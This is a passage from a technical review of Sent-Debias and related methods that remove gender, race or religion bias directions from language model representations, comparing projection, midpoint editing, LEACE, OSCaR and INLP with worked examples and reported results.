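Liang and colleagues keep the first $k$ components, where $k$ is a hyperparameter that the user chooses. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues say that $k$ is usually one in practice, and the example for their package also uses one. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* keeps four components.

These methods define gender as two groups, so removing one direction is enough to make the group averages equal, provided that it is the direction of the difference between them. Removing a second or third component can prevent the failure described above. With differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average difference lies along the second component, so $k = 2$ would include it. But each additional component also removes more of the sentence's other content, and with noisy pairs the later components are likely to reflect topic or grammar as much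 as gender.

With three religions, one direction is generally too few. The averages of three groups normally form a triangle, which spans two dimensions. If the averages lie at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), removing the first axis moves them to (0, 0), (0, 0.87) and (0, −0.87), so the second and third groups are as far apart as before. Making all three averages equal requires $k = 2$, and in general $d$ groups require up to $d - 1$ directions. A user who carries over $k = 1$ from gender to religion, or to the race triples of Meade and colleagues, will probably leave some of the differences between groups in place.

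### Which vector stands for the sentence

The direction also depends on how the user obtains a single vector from the encoder, and users of Sent-Debias have made different choices:

| Study | Encoder | Sentence vector |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | BERT | pooled output, computed from the first token |
| Liang and colleagues | ELMo | sum of the layers' outputs, averaged over tokens |
| Meade and colleagues | BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 | last layer, averaged over tokens |
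| Pérez-Peralta and colleagues (usage example) | BERT | last layer, first token |

For BERT alone, this gives three different vectors. All have the same number of entries, so a program could take a direction estimated from one kind and subtract it from another without raising an error, but the result would be largely meaningless. BERT computes its pooled output by passing the first token's final vector through one more trained layer, which mixes the entries and squashes them into the range from −1 to 1. A direction in the space of first-token vectors therefore does not correspond to the same direction in the space of pooled outputs. The same applies to different layers of an encoder, since each layer transforms the vectors it receives.

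Averaging over tokens can give shorter sentences more influence on the estimate. If a swap changed only the vector of the swapped word, the change in the average would be inversely proportional to the length of the sentence. Sentences from WikiText-2 are on average about three times as long as lines from MELD, so the typical difference vector for MELD would be about three times as long, and the pair would count almost nine times as much in the sum of squares that PCA uses. In a real encoder, the swap also changes the vectors of the surrounding words, which weakens the effect. Still, a mixture of corpora with equal numbers of sentences doesn't necessarily give each corpus equal influence. Scaling every difference $d_i$ to the same length before PCA would correct this, but it would also give more weight to pairs in which the swap barely changed anything.

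With ELMo, Liang and colleagues estimated the direction from averaged vectors but removed it from each token's vector, because their task model processes the tokens one at a time. This also removes the direction from the average, since if no token has a component along $g$, their average has none either. But a direction that captures how the averages differ may not be the best one for individual tokens, because the vectors for "she" and "he" probably differ in other ways than the vectors for the words around them do.

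The package of Pérez-Peralta and colleagues departs further from the original method. It takes a list of word pairs and no text corpus, and its example uses only three pairs (he–she, his–hers and monk–nun). Used this way, it seems to estimate the direction from isolated words, which Liang and colleagues collected natural sentences to avoid. With three pairs, the centred vectors span at most three dimensions, and an oddity in one pair, such as the religious meaning of monk–nun, can strongly affect the result.

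### Estimating the direction again after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes BERT's vectors, so each fine-tuned version needs its own estimate of the bias direction. Liang and colleagues scaled the vectors to a standard length, then applied the projection just before the final classification layer.

Their bias scores before debiasing suggest how much fine-tuning can alter gender associations. On a SEAT test that relates male and female names to mathematics and the arts, pretrained BERT scored 0.254. After fine-tuning on film reviews it scored 1.153, and after fine-tuning on matching questions to passages, −0.581. The change of sign makes it unlikely that the old gender direction would still fit well, though a score on one test does not show how far the direction moved. By the formula for the remaining gap, if fine-tuning turned the average difference by 30 degrees, subtracting the old direction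 would leave half of that difference.

A new estimate requires little computation. The 13,750 templates from WikiText-2 each have a male and a female version, which gives 27,500 sentences, and the encoder processes each once, without any training. PCA then works on a 768 by 768 matrix, however many pairs there are. The greater inconvenience is that each task needs its own direction and the user must keep the sentence pairs. Liang and colleagues leave open whether a debiasing method could remain valid through fine-tuning, or update its estimate efficiently during it.

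The order of the steps is easy to get wrong. In the example from Pérez-Peralta and colleagues, the user first builds the debiased model from the word pairs and then fine-tunes it on film reviews. Unless the program updates the bias direction during training, it keeps subtracting the direction estimated from the encoder before fine-tuning. The classification layer then receives nothing along that old direction, but training can shift gender information into other directions, and the subtraction does not remove it from those.

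## Subtracting the direction from a representation

Once the user has the bias directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$, the projection step takes one line. For each new sentence vector $h$, Liang and colleagues compute

$$\hat{h} = h - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (h \cdot v_j)\, v_j.$$

Sent-Debias repeats the earlier one-direction subtraction for each of the $k$ directions. For $h = (3, 1, 2)$ and the directions $v_1 = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $v_2 = (0, 0, 1)$, the dot products are 2.6 and 2. Subtracting $(1.56, 2.08, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 2)$ from $h$ leaves $(1.44, -1.08, 0)$, which has a dot product of zero with both directions.

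The formula works only if the directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. PCA components always meet this condition, but directions estimated separately, such as one for gender and one for race, usually don't. The formula then subtracts their overlap twice. With the directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, for example, the vector $(1, 0)$ becomes $(-0.36, -0.48)$, which still has a component along the first direction. To avoid this, the user can make the second direction perpendicular to the first by subtracting its projection onto the first, then rescale the result to length 1.

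### What the projection guarantees

The formula guarantees only that the new vector is perpendicular to every direction the user estimated. Liang and colleagues write that it is "orthogonal to the bias subspace V and therefore contains no bias". That follows only if bias means the component inside the estimated subspace, which is how they define it.

Subtracting the estimated gender direction can leave other differences between the male and female versions of a sentence. Suppose, in two dimensions, that the first axis is the estimated gender direction and the two versions are $(1, 0.3)$ and $(-1, -0.1)$. The projection turns them into $(0, 0.3)$ and $(0, -0.1)$. Both are perpendicular to the gender direction, but they still differ. If most pairs differ in the same way, a classifier can use the second axis to tell male sentences from female ones.

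*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, shows that no linear classifier can predict the group better than a constant guess if and only if all groups have the same average vector. The projection therefore prevents linear classifiers from predicting the group only if it removes the whole difference between the averages, and PCA does not ensure this.

### Leaving out the equalize step

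Liang and colleagues dropped the equalize step because they could not pair up all the relevant sentences. That step makes both words of a pair equally distant from every neutral word. The debiased vectors are still orthogonal to the bias subspace, as they point out, but this does not make the distances equal. In the example above, a neutral sentence at $(0.2, 0.5)$ moves to $(0, 0.5)$, which is 0.2 from the male version and 0.6 from the female one. Equalizing would have given both versions the same second coordinate.

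To show that debiasing evens out distances, "Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations" plotted the average vectors of concepts such as science and art before and after debiasing. The concepts looked more nearly equidistant from "man" and "woman" afterwards. This is weak support because the plots were made with t-SNE, a technique for showing high-dimensional data in two dimensions that often distorts distances.

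### Sentences in which gender is a fact

Sent-Debias removes the bias direction from every sentence, even "she gave birth to me", whereas Hard-Debias leaves words like "grandmother" unchanged. Liang and colleagues chose this approach because they found it extremely hard to separate neutral sentences from the rest, and they accepted that it could harm performance on data with many non-neutral sentences. Meade and colleagues describe the method as an attempt to remove all gender information.

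Dev, Li and colleagues (2020), in *OSCaR*, measured this kind of damage for word vectors using a model that predicts whether one sentence implies another. The model gave a 97% probability that "A matriarch sold a watch" implies that a woman sold a watch. After they projected out the gender direction, the probability fell to 16%.

A list of protected words helps only the words on it. Dev and colleagues scored how strongly word vectors still expressed valid gender associations, such as the one between "gentleman" and "brother". Hard-Debias, which uses such lists, lowered the score only from 1.86 to 1.55 for gendered words, but from 1.87 to 0.82 for 1,400 male and female first names. Plain projection, which uses no lists, kept the score for names higher, at 1.39. Listing the sentences that need protection would be harder than listing names.

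Their alternative, OSCaR, rotates vectors instead of deleting a component. It needs a second direction, for a concept that should be independent of gender, such as occupation. If the two directions are 60 degrees apart, OSCaR keeps one fixed and turns the other by 30 degrees to make them perpendicular. Vectors in between turn proportionately, so one halfway between the two directions turns by 15 degrees. Components outside the plane of the two directions stay the same. *VERB* (2021), which presents a tool for visualising debiasing methods, notes that individual associations can survive this operation because it makes only the concepts as a whole perpendicular.

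On GloVe vectors, OSCaR preserved more factual gender information than projection did and reduced stereotyped conclusions about as much. The first two rows of this table cover valid inferences (a lady is a woman, a lady is not a man). The third covers sentences about occupations, which imply nothing about gender.

| Correct judgements with GloVe | No debiasing | Projection | OSCaR |
|---|---|---|---|
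| Conclusion follows | 96.7% | 86.5% | 91.1% |
| Conclusion contradicts | 88.8% | 71.3% | 75.9% |
| Neither | 29.6% | 39.7% | 41.4% |

The second direction would be hard to find for Sent-Debias. A short list of occupations provides one for words, but sentences express stereotypes about many subjects, and each subject would need its own direction.

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022), in *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, tried to separate stereotypical from factual gender information in a model. They used sentences of the form "[noun] examined the farmer for injuries because [pronoun] was caring". When the noun is "nurse" and the pronoun is hidden, any shift towards "she" comes from a stereotype. When the noun is hidden and the pronoun "she" is visible, the pronoun gives factual information about the person. They trained a probe to find a rotation of the vector space in which a few coordinates encode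 the stereotype and others encode the factual information. A filter then neutralizes the stereotype coordinates, except those that matter more for factual gender.

The filter was tested on passages about named people in which the model had to fill in a hidden pronoun, and the name usually made the gender clear. ELECTRA, a relative of BERT, predicted 62.4% of female pronouns correctly before filtering. When the filter removed all stereotype coordinates from the top layer, this fell to 28.0%, while accuracy on male pronouns rose from 68.0% to 73.1%. Keeping the factual coordinates brought accuracy on female pronouns back to 64.2%. The smaller version of BERT recovered much less, going from 71.2% to 53.1% and then to 58.4%. Removing every stereotype coordinate can therefore reduce accuracy far more for one gender's pronouns than for the other's.

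In larger models, stereotypes and factual gender seem hard to separate. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, edited the weights of Llama models using stereotyped prompts ("The salesperson laughed because") and factual ones ("The king laughed because"). They then measured how strongly a word's stereotype and its factual gender each affected the choice between "he" and "she". In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, erasing the stereotype without protecting factual gender left 40% of the stereotype's effect and 49% of the factual effect. Protecting factual gender raised these figures to 49% and 64%. Even with protection, the edit erased 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender in each layer, along with about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype.

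Whether to keep factual gender depends on the application. A program that writes about a woman needs it to keep calling her "she", but a program that sorts job applications doesn't. Limisiewicz and Mareček warn that a classifier could easily recover a person's gender from the vectors their method filters, and they consider the method unsuitable for tasks such as predicting occupations from biographies when the training data are biased. Removing gender from every sentence, as Sent-Debias tries to do, makes more sense for such tasks.

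### Moving to the midpoint instead of zero

Setting the component along the bias direction to zero assumes that zero is a neutral value, which it often isn't. Suppose male sentences have a component of +5 along the direction and female sentences have +3. Setting the component to zero moves male sentences by five units and female sentences by three, while setting it to the midpoint, 4, moves each sentence by only one. Both edits give all sentences the same component, which removes the difference between the groups along this direction.

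*LEACE* proves that, for a fixed direction, the constant that leaves the overall average unchanged gives the smallest mean squared change to the vectors. When the groups are of equal size, the overall average is the midpoint between the group averages. If 80% of the sentences were at +5 and 20% at +3, the best constant would be 4.6, with a mean squared change of 0.64. The midpoint would give 1, and zero would give 21.8.

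Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used the midpoint version, called affine editing, to reduce race and gender bias in hiring decisions by large language models. For an activation $v$ (the vector for one token at one layer), a race or gender direction $u_d$ and the average activations $r_{d,+}$ and $r_{d,-}$ of the two groups, the edit is

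$$v' = v - \sum_{d} \left(v \cdot u_d - b_d\right) u_d, \qquad b_d = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_{d,+} \cdot u_d + r_{d,-} \cdot u_d\right).$$

Setting every $b_d$ to zero gives the projection formula of Sent-Debias. In the example, $b = 4$, so a male sentence at 5 moves by −1 and a female sentence at 3 moves by +1. The sum runs over race and gender, so if their directions overlap, each correction slightly changes the other.

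Karvonen and Marks compute $u_d$ by taking the difference between the group averages, dividing each entry by its standard deviation, and scaling the result to length 1. This gives less weight to entries that vary a lot for other reasons. But $u_d$ no longer points exactly along the difference between the averages, so the edit can leave part of that difference in place. *LEACE* avoids this by rescaling the vectors themselves, projecting, and then reversing the rescaling.

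In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks found that zeroing worked for Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Affine editing reduced bias in all of these models, though it lowered general test scores more for Gemma-3 than for the other two. Karvonen and Marks suggest that Gemma-3 is more sensitive because its activations are exceptionally large. This would fit the offset explanation if the groups' average position along the direction is far from zero in the Gemma-3 models, but they do not report that position.

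The choice of constant matters much less in the original use of Sent-Debias. Liang and colleagues trained a new linear classifier on the debiased vectors, and such a classifier can offset any constant shift by adjusting its constant term. By contrast, a language model's later layers already have fixed weights, trained on components near 4 rather than 0. The constant also matters when a program compares sentences by cosine similarity, since adding the same vector to all their representations changes the angles between them.

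### Where to apply the subtraction

The simplest place is between a frozen encoder and a linear classifier. With one direction $g$ and classifier weights $w$, the classifier's score is

$$w \cdot \hat{h} = \left(w - (w \cdot g)\,g\right) \cdot h.$$

Debiasing the vector therefore has the same effect as removing the component along $g$ from the classifier's weights. However long the classifier trains, it cannot use the vector's component along $g$, but it can still use gender information in other directions.

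One can also subtract the direction from a language model's last hidden state, just before the model predicts a word. Meade and colleagues needed such a placement to score debiased models on their word predictions. GPT-2 scores each possible next word by the dot product of the last hidden state with a vector for that word, so the relative probability of "he" and "she" depends on the difference between their vectors. If the bias direction coincided with that difference, removing it would make "he" and "she" equally likely after any text, even "The king laughed because". No later layer could correct this, so subtracting the direction here risks removing factual information about gender.

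If the subtraction happens earlier in the network, later layers can undo it. When a program edits only the first token's vector, the next layer can copy gender information back into it from the vector for "she". Later layers can also recover gender through non-linear computation. Suppose one remaining coordinate is 2 or −2 in male sentences and 1 or −1 in female ones, with both signs equally common. Both averages are zero, so the coordinate is useless to a linear classifier, but a layer that computes its absolute value turns it into a clear gender signal.

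Limisiewicz and Mareček filtered only the top layers for this reason. In the larger version of BERT, the average squared effect of neutral nouns on the choice of pronoun was 0.099 before filtering. It fell to 0.051 with one layer filtered and 0.015 with two, but only to 0.033 with four, so filtering more layers does not always reduce it further.

Karvonen and Marks go further and edit every token at every layer while the model runs. *LEACE* describes a similar procedure, concept scrubbing, which erases the concept from each layer in turn. If a layer rebuilds the signal in linear form, the next edit can remove it before it reaches later layers, but each additional edit risks removing useful information.

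Further training can also undo the subtraction, even when the projection stays in place, as it does in the example from Pérez-Peralta and colleagues. Dev and colleagues instead debiased the word vectors at the input of RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, and then let fine-tuning update all the weights, including those vectors, so training could restore the direction.

In that experiment, projection did not impair the model's use of factual gender. The fine-tuned model recognised 99.7% of valid conclusions, compared with 98.4% without debiasing. It also judged 41.8% of the neutral cases correctly, up from 32.1%, so fine-tuning had not undone all of the debiasing. The model may have relearned factual gender during training or drawn it from directions that the projection left unchanged, but the results do not distinguish between these explanations.

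## Whether a social bias lies along one direction

Liang and colleagues hypothesize that each attribute has one bias subspace that holds across all possible sentences. For gender, most users reduce that subspace to a single direction. The phrase "bias direction" then combines four claims:

- The encoder represents the attribute linearly, so a straight direction captures it and no curved surface is needed.
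- One dimension is enough.
- The same direction holds in every context, whatever the topic, layer or prompt.
- The direction carries only the unwanted bias and nothing that the user wants to keep.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose that changing "she" to "he" shifts a vector by (2, 0) in sentences about sport and by (0, 2) in sentences about medicine. Gender is linear and one-dimensional within each topic, but its direction depends on the topic. The average difference is (1, 1). Projecting it out makes the overall male and female averages equal, but leaves a difference of (1, −1) in the sport sentences and (−1, 1) in the medical ones. Each of these is 71% as long as the original difference, so anyone who knows the topic can still tell the male sentences from the female ones.

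### Straight or curved

*Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* directly tests whether gender bias is linear in word2vec and GloVe vectors. Its method, kernel PCA, maps each word vector $w$ to a longer vector $\Phi(w)$, whose entries are non-linear functions of the original ones, and looks for directions in the new space. Suppose male words form a circle of radius 2 around the origin and female words a circle of radius 1. No straight line separates the two groups. But if $\Phi(w)$ includes the squares of the original entries, those squares sum to 4 for male words and 1 for female words, so a single direction in the new space separates the groups.

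The mapped vectors can be infinitely long, so the method never computes them. It needs only their dot products, which a kernel function $\kappa(w, z)$ supplies. After removing $k$ directions, the dot product of two words becomes

$$\kappa(w, z) - \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_j(w)\,\beta_j(z),$$

where $\beta_j(w)$ is the position of $w$ along the $j$-th direction in the mapped space. With the ordinary dot product as the kernel, this gives the same subspace as Hard-Debias, so the linear and curved versions are directly comparable.

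Vargas and Cotterell compared them on four tasks. The first was WEAT, the word-level test on which SEAT is modelled. They used it to measure how much more closely male names associate with career words than with family words. For the second, they counted the male-leaning words among each profession's 100 nearest neighbours and correlated the count with the profession's original gender lean. For the third, they trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and had it predict the gender of 4,000 others. Finally, they checked how well the similarity between words matched human ratings, since debiasing should not change that match.

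| Vectors | Task | No debiasing | Linear | RBF kernel | Sigmoid kernel | Laplace kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | Career–family effect size | 1.622 | 1.327 | 1.321 | 1.319 | 1.311 |
| | Profession correlation | 0.740 | 0.675 | 0.678 | 0.675 | 0.708 |
| | Gender classification accuracy | 97.4% | 70.2% | 71.6% | 71.5% | 72.0% |
| | Match with human similarity ratings | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
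| GloVe | Career–family effect size | 1.749 | 1.160 | 1.166 | 1.165 | 1.443 |
| | Profession correlation | 0.758 | 0.675 | 0.681 | 0.680 | 0.715 |
| | Gender classification accuracy | 97.8% | 75.7% | 75.4% | 75.3% | 91.4% |
| | Match with human similarity ratings | 0.302 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.305 |

The RBF (radial basis function) and sigmoid kernels did about as well as the linear method, and the Laplace kernel was often worse. Polynomial kernels up to the fourth degree did not improve WEAT results either. Vargas and Cotterell conclude that a linear subspace captures gender bias well, but they limit this conclusion to the kernels they tried and say another non-linear method might work better.

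In the comparison, these curved subspaces removed no more bias than a straight one, but the straight one still left some behind. After linear debiasing, the career–family association in word2vec was still 1.327, about four-fifths of its original size. Both versions also learn gender from pairs of words like "man" and "woman". If part of a stereotype appears only in how "nurse" differs from "surgeon", neither version has any examples of it.

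The scores may also be nearly identical because the RBF kernel method is itself nearly linear at some settings. For vectors of length 1, the kernel equals $e^{-2\gamma(1 - w \cdot z)}$, where $\gamma$ is adjustable. When $\gamma$ is small, this is almost a linear function of the dot product $w \cdot z$. However, Vargas and Cotterell searched over kernel settings and found that they had little effect, which makes this explanation less likely.

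One would also expect static vectors to have linear structure. GloVe's dot products track the logarithms of co-occurrence counts, so a word's dot product with the vector for "he" minus the vector for "she" roughly tracks how much more often the word occurs near "he" than near "she". A gender direction therefore almost follows from the training objective. This argument does not apply to sentence encoders, which pass their vectors through many non-linear layers. Static vectors also cannot be used to test whether a direction holds across contexts, because each word has the same vector in every context.

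*Is She Even Relevant?* gives better evidence of linearity for contextual encoders. It trained a Dutch BERT from scratch on about 26 million words from 508 books and, at intervals during training, fitted a linear classifier to the vectors of gendered words such as "king" and "queen". Accuracy on words the classifier had not been trained on rose from chance to just above 92%, levelling off after about 20 passes through the data. A single direction therefore separates male from female words quite well, but gender is part of what these words mean, so the result is only weak evidence about stereotypes.

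### Counting dimensions with explained variance

The usual evidence that one dimension is enough is the share of variance that each principal component explains. To check that the dominant component in their ten word pairs was not due to chance, Bolukbasi and colleagues drew ten random vectors in 300 dimensions and repeated this a thousand times. Random vectors in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each component explains roughly a tenth of the variance and the shares decline gradually.

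Random vectors make a weak control because real word vectors share structure unrelated to gender. *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors* (2019) repeated the analysis with other controls. One of them, which *The Geometry of Distributed Representations for Better Alignment* (2020) describes, pairs a random word with a gendered one, such as chair–woman. Both works conclude that static vectors have roughly one important gender direction and that the other directions look no different from chance.

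Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether each gender pair could be used to classify stereotypes. They asked crowd workers for words that are gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and words with stereotypical associations, such as "sewing" and "football". They took the 50 most frequent male and 50 most frequent female suggestions of each kind and classified each word by which member of a pair it was closer to. Using she–he, they correctly classified 92% of the definitional words and 89% of the stereotypical ones. The lowest accuracy was 75%, for Mary–John on definitional words and female–male on stereotypical ones. Pairs of words that define gender can therefore also separate male stereotypes from female ones, at least for the most obvious examples. However, they allow that the gender subspace could have more than one dimension.

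### One component or two in ELMo

Two studies from 2019 applied the same analysis to ELMo and found different numbers of dominant components. Basta, Costa-jussà and Casas (2019), in *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, sampled news sentences containing one of the usual gender words, swapped it for its counterpart, and compared ELMo's vectors for the two words. One component dominated, though less than in static vectors.

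Basta and colleagues suggest that this smaller share may mean less bias, but ELMo gives the same word different vectors in different sentences, and that alone would make the differences less parallel. They also report that profession words have an average absolute cosine of 0.03 with the gender direction in ELMo, compared with 0.08 in word2vec. These figures are not directly comparable, because chance cosines shrink as the number of dimensions $d$ grows. For random directions the average is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.046 for word2vec's 300 dimensions and 0.025 for the 1,024 dimensions that ELMo vectors usually have. These baselines are rough because real vectors do not point evenly in all directions, but they suggest that professions lean only modestly along the gender direction in word2vec and hardly at all in ELMo.

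Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings*, swapped the gender of the gendered words in 400 sentences. They compared the vectors of the occupation word in each sentence, such as "secretary" in "The developer corrected the secretary because she made a mistake", rather than those of the swapped word. They found two main components, which they call contextual gender and occupational gender. When they plotted a few occupation words, the first component separated male contexts from female ones, and the second separated "lawyer" and "developer" from "cashier" and "nurse".

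Much of the disagreement probably comes from where in the sentence the vector is taken. Any comparison at the swapped word will mostly reflect the difference between "he" and "she" as words. An occupation word is the same in both versions, so its vector changes only through the information the encoder carries over from the pronoun.

Liang and colleagues computed their BERT sentence representation from the vector of the first token. This token is the same in every sentence, so all of its gender difference comes from context, as with the occupation word. The finding of two components is therefore more relevant to Sent-Debias on BERT than the finding of one. An average over all tokens mixes the two cases.

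The label "occupational gender" can mislead, though, because subtracting one version from the other cancels whatever the vector for "nurse" has in common across both. A second component in the differences can only mean that the swap affects occupations differently, for example by moving "nurse" in a different direction from "developer". The fixed association between nursing and women remains in the midpoint of the pair, which PCA on pair differences does not use.

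In the same paper, Zhao, Wang and colleagues replaced each ELMo vector with the average of the vectors from the original and the gender-swapped sentence, which removes the whole difference between them, whatever its direction. They tested this on a system that works out whom a pronoun refers to. Before any debiasing, the system scored 29.6 points higher on stereotypical sentences than on anti-stereotypical ones, in cases where only meaning could settle the answer. With averaged ELMo vectors and debiased GloVe vectors, the gap was still 11.1 points. Retraining the system on gender-swapped text as well reduced the gap to 1.0. The pronoun's gender could still reach the system through the GloVe vectors, so the test does not isolate the effect of averaging. But it suggests that even the complete difference between "he" and "she" versions does not contain all of the stereotype.

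### Attributes with more than two groups

For race, religion or age, one dimension is usually too few even if everything is linear, as the earlier example with three religions showed. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, though for images rather than sentences. They used CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared vector space, on photographs of faces labelled with two genders, seven racial groups and nine age bands. To find the bias subspace, they used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear probe, projects out the directions it uses and repeats. They then tested how well a new linear probe could still predict the attribute.

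| Attribute | Chance | No removal | 1 direction removed | 5 removed | 10 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 50.0% | 94.7% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% |
| Race (7 groups) | 14.3% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% |
| Age (9 groups) | 11.1% | 60.2% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

For race and age, removing one direction made no difference. This is expected, since seven groups can differ along up to six dimensions and nine groups along up to eight. Applying Sent-Debias to race with $k = 1$ would probably give a similar result if sentence encoders represent race in a comparable way.

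The gender row is more surprising because two averages differ along only one direction, yet the probe still performed far above chance after ten removals. *Is She Even Relevant?* reports that Ravfogel and colleagues, who introduced INLP, likewise argue that gender information is spread across hundreds of directions.

Such findings partly reflect how INLP chooses its directions, so they are weaker evidence against removing a single direction than they seem. Suppose male sentences average (1, 1) and female sentences (−1, −1), and the second entry has four times the variance of the first. The best linear probe then weights the first entry four times as heavily as the second. Projecting out that direction leaves 51% of the distance between the averages, so another probe can still predict gender. Projecting out (1, 1), the direction of the difference between the averages, would have removed the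 whole distance. *LEACE* shows that no linear probe could then do better than a constant guess.

Gender can be predicted from hundreds of directions, even though removing one well-chosen direction prevents any linear probe from detecting it. Whether Sent-Debias finds that direction depends on how close its top principal component is to the average difference between male and female sentence representations.

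A direction can involve every coordinate (entry) of a vector, so testing coordinates one at a time can't rule out a single gender direction. In the Dutch BERT, the best single coordinate predicted gender with 77% accuracy, and leaving it out hardly lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used all the others. The paper presents these results as evidence that no single direction captures gender. But if all 768 entries are slightly higher for male words, the gender direction is $(1, 1, \dots, 1)/\sqrt{768}$, and deleting one entry changes almost nothing even though gender lies along exactly one direction. The paper's own classifier reaches its 92% accuracy with one direction.

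Zhao, Li and colleagues show that an earlier debiasing method, which replaced the 100 coordinates (out of 512) most predictive of an attribute with neutral values, lowered the probe's accuracy by less than one percentage point for each of the three attributes. Subtracting a direction, as Sent-Debias does, is at least the right kind of operation for information spread over so many coordinates.

### Across the layers of BERT

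In *Investigating Gender Bias in BERT*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and Poria (2021) hypothesize that in each layer "there exists a low-dimensional context-independent subspace that encodes gender information". This is close to Liang and colleagues' hypothesis, but applied to each layer separately. They wrote a male and a female version of a text that uses eleven gendered words, such as "queen" and "aunt", in the same context. At each layer, they subtracted one version's vectors from the other's at every word position and applied PCA to the differences. Then they checked how well a threshold along each component separated 404 female words from 595 male ones.

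The first component separated the words well at every layer, and in the middle layers the second component separated them about equally well. Bhardwaj and colleagues also compared each layer's components with the first component of the input layer. The first components stayed similar to it at every layer, and the second components also became more similar to it in the middle layers. They infer that the second component adds hardly any new gender information and that one direction per layer is enough.

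A rise in the second component's cosine with the input layer's gender direction could also mean that the input direction now lies partly along both components, so removing only the first would miss some of it. The two components of a layer are perpendicular, so the squares of their cosines with any third direction sum to at most 1. If the second component has a cosine of 0.6 with the input direction, the first can have at most 0.8.

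Their debiasing procedure supports the same conclusion. It projects out the gender direction at the input layer, recomputes the next layer from the edited vectors, estimates a new direction there, and repeats this through the last layer. The new directions were much less similar to the input layer's direction than those estimated before debiasing. PCA returns a top component even from noise, so these later directions may not encode gender. If they do, the network represents gender in ways that the first projection did not remove.

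The experiment is much more informative about layers than about contexts, because the differences come from one artificial passage full of words of the same gender, while a typical sentence has one pronoun and many neutral words. Bhardwaj and colleagues also report that adding more gender pairs made the principal directions harder to find, which casts some doubt on the idea that all contexts share a subspace.

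### Across sentences

Liang and colleagues' method requires the bias direction to hold across ordinary sentences. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) compared two kinds of context for a related attribute, grammatical gender. Every noun in Spanish and French has one. In Spanish, for example, "luna" (moon) is feminine and "sol" (sun) is masculine. They took about 6,000 inanimate nouns in each language, placed them in neutral templates and in Wikipedia sentences, and estimated a direction from each source with four BERT-like encoders.

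They scored each direction by how much projection reduced the gap between masculine and feminine nouns and how much of the gap between pairs like "actor" and "actriz" remained. The second gap should remain because those words refer to men and women.

Directions from templates removed 95.7% to 98.9% of the noun gap, and directions from Wikipedia removed 94.8% to 98.2%. Xiao and Li conclude that templates are consistently better, but Wikipedia scores higher in three of the six combinations of language and model on their own combined measure, which balances the two aims. The small size of the difference matters more for the question of stability, because it shows that thousands of nouns in very different contexts gave directions that worked almost equally well. However, grammatical gender is a favourable case, because it follows fixed rules and shows up in articles and adjectives throughout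 the text, whereas a stereotype depends on the subject.

Xiao and Li also compared three ways of estimating the direction. The difference between the two group averages had the highest combined score, 0.870. Two standard classifiers, a linear support vector machine and linear discriminant analysis, scored 0.771 and 0.578. This agrees with the argument above that a classifier's direction is a poor choice for removal. They did not test PCA on pairs.

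The result for the Dutch BERT is less encouraging. After finding the direction that separates gendered words, the researchers tested it on profession words in 5,148 short sentences such as "De vrouw is een loodgieter" ("The woman is a plumber"). If the direction had the same meaning everywhere, the vector for "plumber" should fall on the female side here and on the male side when the subject is a man. Profession words fell on the expected side in 82.5% of sentences that matched a stereotype, but in only 43.7% of those that contradicted one. For women in stereotypically male professions, the figure was 83% when the profession's name had a feminine ending and 9% when it did not.

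The researchers conclude that the model often fails to use explicit cues, which may well be true, since it is small and had little training data. But the encoder might instead record the subject's gender at the profession word along a different direction from the one that separates "king" from "queen", as the two components in ELMo suggest. One could test this by training a new classifier directly on the profession words and seeing whether it recovers the subject's gender.

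### Across prompts

The same question arises for prompts in large language models, where the findings of two studies from 2025 seem to conflict. Karvonen and Marks report that Nguyen and Tan, in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, erased a subspace that encodes race in the small models Gemma-2B and Llama-3.2-3B. This reduced bias by about half, but the subspace generalised poorly from one prompt template to another.

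Karvonen and Marks chose their test partly in response to this. They estimated the race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios, such as decisions about hiring or credit, then tested the edit on real résumés in prompts that included details about the employer. Before the edit, interview rates for otherwise identical candidates differed by up to 12 percentage points. After it, they usually differed by less than 1 point and always by less than 2.5.

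The directions also transferred to a different signal of race. The synthetic scenarios indicated a person's group through names, pronouns or explicit descriptions, whereas one test used anonymous résumés that mentioned either a historically Black institution (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly white one (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions, and the edit again removed most of the difference. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that the colleges also differ in prestige and other respects, but a direction estimated from race alone should not have removed a preference based purely on prestige.

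Several differences between the studies could explain the conflict, including how they found the subspace. Nguyen and Tan used Distributed Alignment Search, which trains a subspace so that swapping its contents between two inputs changes the model's answer as a change of race would. This training can overfit to peculiarities of the training prompt. Karvonen and Marks averaged activations over all token positions and took the difference, which leaves less room for overfitting.

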